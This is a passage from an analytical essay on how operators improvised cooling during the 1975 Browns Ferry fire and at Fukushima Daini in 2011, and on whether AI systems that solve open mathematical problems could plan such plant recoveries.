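Workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had opened a sealed hole in a wall to add cables, and were using a candle flame to check a temporary seal for air leaks. According to NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), the seal caught fire. The workers fought the flames on their side without realising that a draught was drawing the fire through the wall to the other side, where it burned control cables for two reactors. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire damaged cables for both the safety systems and their backups. It disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's.

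Unit 1's operator shut the reactor down soon after 12:51 p.m. From 12:55, the unit lost its normal water supply and most of its instruments, according to the campaign group CCNR. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that control panel lights were also giving false indications. The operator checked what was still supplying water, found only the control rod drive pump, and turned it up to maximum.

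That pump supplies the high-pressure water that moves the control rods, and some of its water ends up in the reactor. The pump can work against full reactor pressure, but its flow is small. A reactor still gives off heat after shutdown, and this one was boiling away about 240 gallons of water a minute, according to What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire*. The condensate booster pumps, part of the normal water supply, could deliver much more, but only at lower pressure, so the operators opened relief valves at 1:20 p.m. to lower the pressure, according to an accident sequence from the NRC.

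This was risky because releasing steam also removed water from the reactor. The water level fell from its normal 201 inches above the core to 43 inches before the booster pumps made up the loss. At that level, the core was about an hour from being exposed. At 6 p.m. the relief valves failed closed, and the crew had only the control rod drive pumps to supply water until it regained control of the valves at 9:50. By then the reactor was giving off less heat, so these small pumps had less water to replace. Normal shutdown cooling began at 9:10 the next morning.

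Within two weeks of the fire, the NRC told every operating plant to make sure its emergency procedures covered alternative ways of cooling the reactor. Losing the same systems should therefore have been a foreseen upset for a later crew.

### Fukushima Daini, March 2011

Fukushima Daini has four reactors and stands about 12 km south of Fukushima Daiichi. All four shut down automatically in the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The tsunami then flooded the shoreline buildings housing the pumps that carry the reactors' heat to the sea. *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response* (Kawamura and Narabayashi, 2021) reports that Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all their heat removal and emergency core cooling. Part of Unit 3's equipment stayed dry, and that reactor was below 100°C by the next day.

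Unlike Daiichi, the plant kept an outside power line and most of its instruments. TEPCO's *List of Documents concerning the Response Status at Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), an account by the company that ran both plants, reports that about half of the instruments at Unit 1 and all of those at the other units still worked.

A pump driven by the reactor's own steam kept each core covered while operators lowered the pressure. They then switched to the make-up water system. It was not designed to inject water into a reactor, but the company had already prepared that use as an accident measure. At Unit 1, the tsunami had cut power to the valves that operators needed, so the operators opened them by hand.

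Each reactor's steam went into a pool inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. With nothing cooling them, the pools in all three units passed 100°C on the morning of 12 March and could no longer hold down the pressure. The crews had to improvise, so they ran cold make-up water into the pools through the drain line of a cooler in the flammable gas control system. They also alternated the make-up water between the reactor and sprays inside the containment. This slowed the rise in pressure but did not stop it.

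To restore proper cooling, the staff had to find out which pumps they could save. Naohiro Masuda, the site superintendent, was reluctant to send people to the shore during a tsunami warning. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* (2021), a feature based on interviews, describes how he wrote the times and intensities of the aftershocks on a whiteboard, which showed that the gaps between them were getting longer. At about 10 p.m. he sent out four teams of ten. They worked by flashlight among debris and standing water, and ran for high ground at each aftershock. By about 5 a.m. staff in the emergency centre knew that one of the two heat-removal systems needed fewer new motors, and they chose to repair that one.

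Staff cleaned some of Unit 1's wet motors, but their electrical insulation did not recover, so the military flew in replacements. Power came partly from a building up to 800 metres away. In *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response*, Masuda (2014) reports that about 200 people laid 9 km of cable within a day, a job that would usually take 20 people more than a month. They began with Unit 2 but prioritized Unit 1 when the trends in the readings changed. Unit 1's heat removal restarted at 1:24 a.m. on 14 March, about two hours before staff would have had to vent steam from the containment. All four reactors were below 100°C by the following morning.

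### How much was new

| | Browns Ferry Unit 1 | Fukushima Daini |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Which pumps still delivered water | Pressures, temperatures and water levels; after the inspection, the damage to each pump |
| Missing | Emergency cooling, most instruments, trustworthy panel lights | Heat removal, working motors, power at the shore, most maintenance contractors |
| Invented | A cooling route using relief valves and booster pumps | Cooling the pool through another system's drain line; a temporary power network |
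| Who decided | The plant's operating staff | The superintendent and emergency centre, with shift supervisors directing the operators |
| Earlier knowledge | The pressure at which each pump could deliver water | The plant's design, existing accident measures, cable and motor work |

Neither group had a precedent for its whole situation, but both knew the parts well. The Browns Ferry operators understood that lowering the pressure would let them use a different pump. At Daini, operations manager Takaki Mishima said that he and Masuda had both worked in design. This gave them confidence to judge what the plant could withstand and "how we could work around the loss of a given function". Such knowledge includes what a piece of equipment can physically do, such as carry water from one place to another, as well as what it is for.

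Where they could, the Daini crews tried things they could easily undo. The crew in the control room for Units 1 and 2 switched on the containment's air-cooling system, hoping it would help even though it had no source of cooling. The temperature fell. The supervisor of Units 3 and 4 heard about this and did the same, with the same result. If it had not worked, the crews could have switched the system off again.

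They also prepared the next option before the current one failed. While make-up water was still slowing the rise in pressure, staff set up the venting line so that they had only one valve left to open. Kawamura and Narabayashi consider this habit of adding alternatives one of the main lessons of the recovery.

Some of the skills needed to carry out the plan were also missing. TEPCO's employees could not lift the new motors off the truck, because contractors normally did that work. The few contractors still on site helped them, and an experienced engineer from one of the contracting firms connected the cables. As after Browns Ferry, the plant later prepared for work it had first improvised. By 2014 it had teams practising motor replacement, pump repair, cable connection and debris removal once or twice a month.

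Someone also needs the authority to depart from the usual way of working and to refuse a bad idea. Some inspection teams at Daini wanted to power the other units' pumps from Unit 3's supply, which would have been quicker. According to the interviews, Masuda refused because an overload could have disabled the plant's only working cooling system. TEPCO's account shows that some cables did run from Unit 3's building, so he probably limited the load rather than ruling out the idea. In the simulated emergencies that Roth and colleagues studied, by contrast, most crews did not realise they were free to start the emergency pumps.

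It is hard to tell how much each of these conditions mattered, because both cases are successes and much of the evidence comes from people closely involved in the Daini recovery or from their employer. *The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA* (Nakanishi, 2022) attributes Daini's survival to how staff made sense of events, felt safe to speak up and communicated across groups. That may be right, but the surviving power line is at least as good an explanation. Daiichi had the same emergency organisation, twelve teams under one chief, and struggled under much worse conditions. Kawamura, who works for TEPCO, and Narabayashi think this structure suits foreseen emergencies but leaves the chief with too much to manage in unforeseen ones.

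### When improvisation makes matters worse

Like the crews at Daini, the operator at Toledo who sent naphtha to an idle gas plant improvised by using equipment for something other than its normal purpose. The idea made some sense, since the gas plant had empty vessels and the crude unit had too much liquid. But nobody on the night shift knew that the outlet of the gas plant's tower was closed.

Opening the valve was reversible only until naphtha reached the furnaces and the ground. A trial is therefore only as safe as its monitoring. Before opening the valve, the crew could have checked the tower's outlet, assigned someone to watch the tower's level, and agreed on a reading at which to stop. The crew was short of the time and people needed to do this.

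The Browns Ferry fire also began with a makeshift tool, a candle used to test for leaks, although this may have been normal practice there. The test was small and cheap, and the workers expected it to change nothing, but it put a flame next to highly combustible material. The NRC later told plants to consider assigning someone only to watch for danger during such work, with a direct line to the control room.

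### Open problems that AI has solved

A closed-set classifier needs examples of the problem it is working on, but results in mathematics show that not all AI does. This undercuts the argument that only people can innovate without prior data. An open problem has no known solution to copy, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with the company's Claude models.

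*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given a model. Most were full solutions, and many of the rest settled special cases. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so the model was doing more than searching for exceptions to conjectures.

These proofs also built on earlier work. In a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument for a related problem. Alpöge suggested combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and Claude then led much of the rest. Operators do something similar when they combine relief valves with a booster pump. The pumping problem at Browns Ferry is far easier than the Riemann hypothesis, and a current reasoning model with an accurate list of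 the surviving equipment could probably solve it.

### What makes a damaged plant different

Mathematicians can check a proof before anyone relies on it. A program called Lean can verify every step, and 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. If a proof turns out to be wrong, its author can withdraw or repair it, as happened with 17 of the 372. The model got no result on roughly ten of every eleven problems, but those failures used up only computing time. The operators at Browns Ferry could not have repeatedly let the water out of the reactor to compare plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which excludes many plant actions.

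A simulator is the closest thing a plant has to a proof checker, but it may not match the plant's current condition. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a similar problem in mathematics, on a website where AI agents sometimes produced valid proofs of questions that someone had mistranslated into Lean. At Browns Ferry, a plan to start emergency pumps whose cables had burned would have worked in a simulator of the intact plant. Operators can also be wrong about the plant's condition, as the night shift at Toledo was, so whoever makes the plan, human or machine, has to find out what has changed.

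Some of those facts can only be gathered by people on site. At Daini, the only way to find out whether a cleaned motor would work again was to clean it and measure the insulation. An AI system in the emergency centre would also have had to wait for the inspection teams, but it might have helped by listing which measurements would most affect the choice of repair.

The timing of the recovery at Daini's Unit 1 also suggests that faster thinking would have saved little. About 58 hours passed between the first tsunami wave and the restart of heat removal:

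| Stage | Approximate hours |
|---|---|
| Waiting until it was safe enough to inspect | 7 |
| Inspecting the damage | 7 |
| Finding motors, cable and other materials and bringing them to the site | 26 |
| Replacing motors, laying cable and restarting | 18 |

Software might have shortened the search for matching motors, and it could have updated the pressure forecasts continuously, but travel and physical work took most of the time. At Browns Ferry, the operators had about 25 minutes between losing their main systems and opening the relief valves, and they could act from the control room. Quick advice would have been more valuable there, as long as it did not rely on the false panel lights. OpenAI's model used about three hours of ordinary computing per mathematical result on average, which would be too slow for such an upset. However, a plant recovery should usually need much less reasoning.

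The experiments described so far do not show whether a model can devise a recovery of this kind. Alhazmi's models could pick a suitable remedy from a list, the models Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested were given the fault, and the underwater vehicle's model only had to decide whether to surface.

A closer test would disable a random set of systems on a full plant simulator and let the model operate anything that still worked, without giving it a list of remedies. Replaying Browns Ferry would prove little, because it is probably in the models' training data. The simulator with the disabled systems would stand in for the real plant, and the model should try out its plans on a separate one that does not include the damage. Results from the field checks it requested would take a realistic time to arrive, and some checks would put the field operator in danger. The model would get only one attempt,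 so a plan that drained the reactor too soon would count as a failure even if the model's next idea was right.
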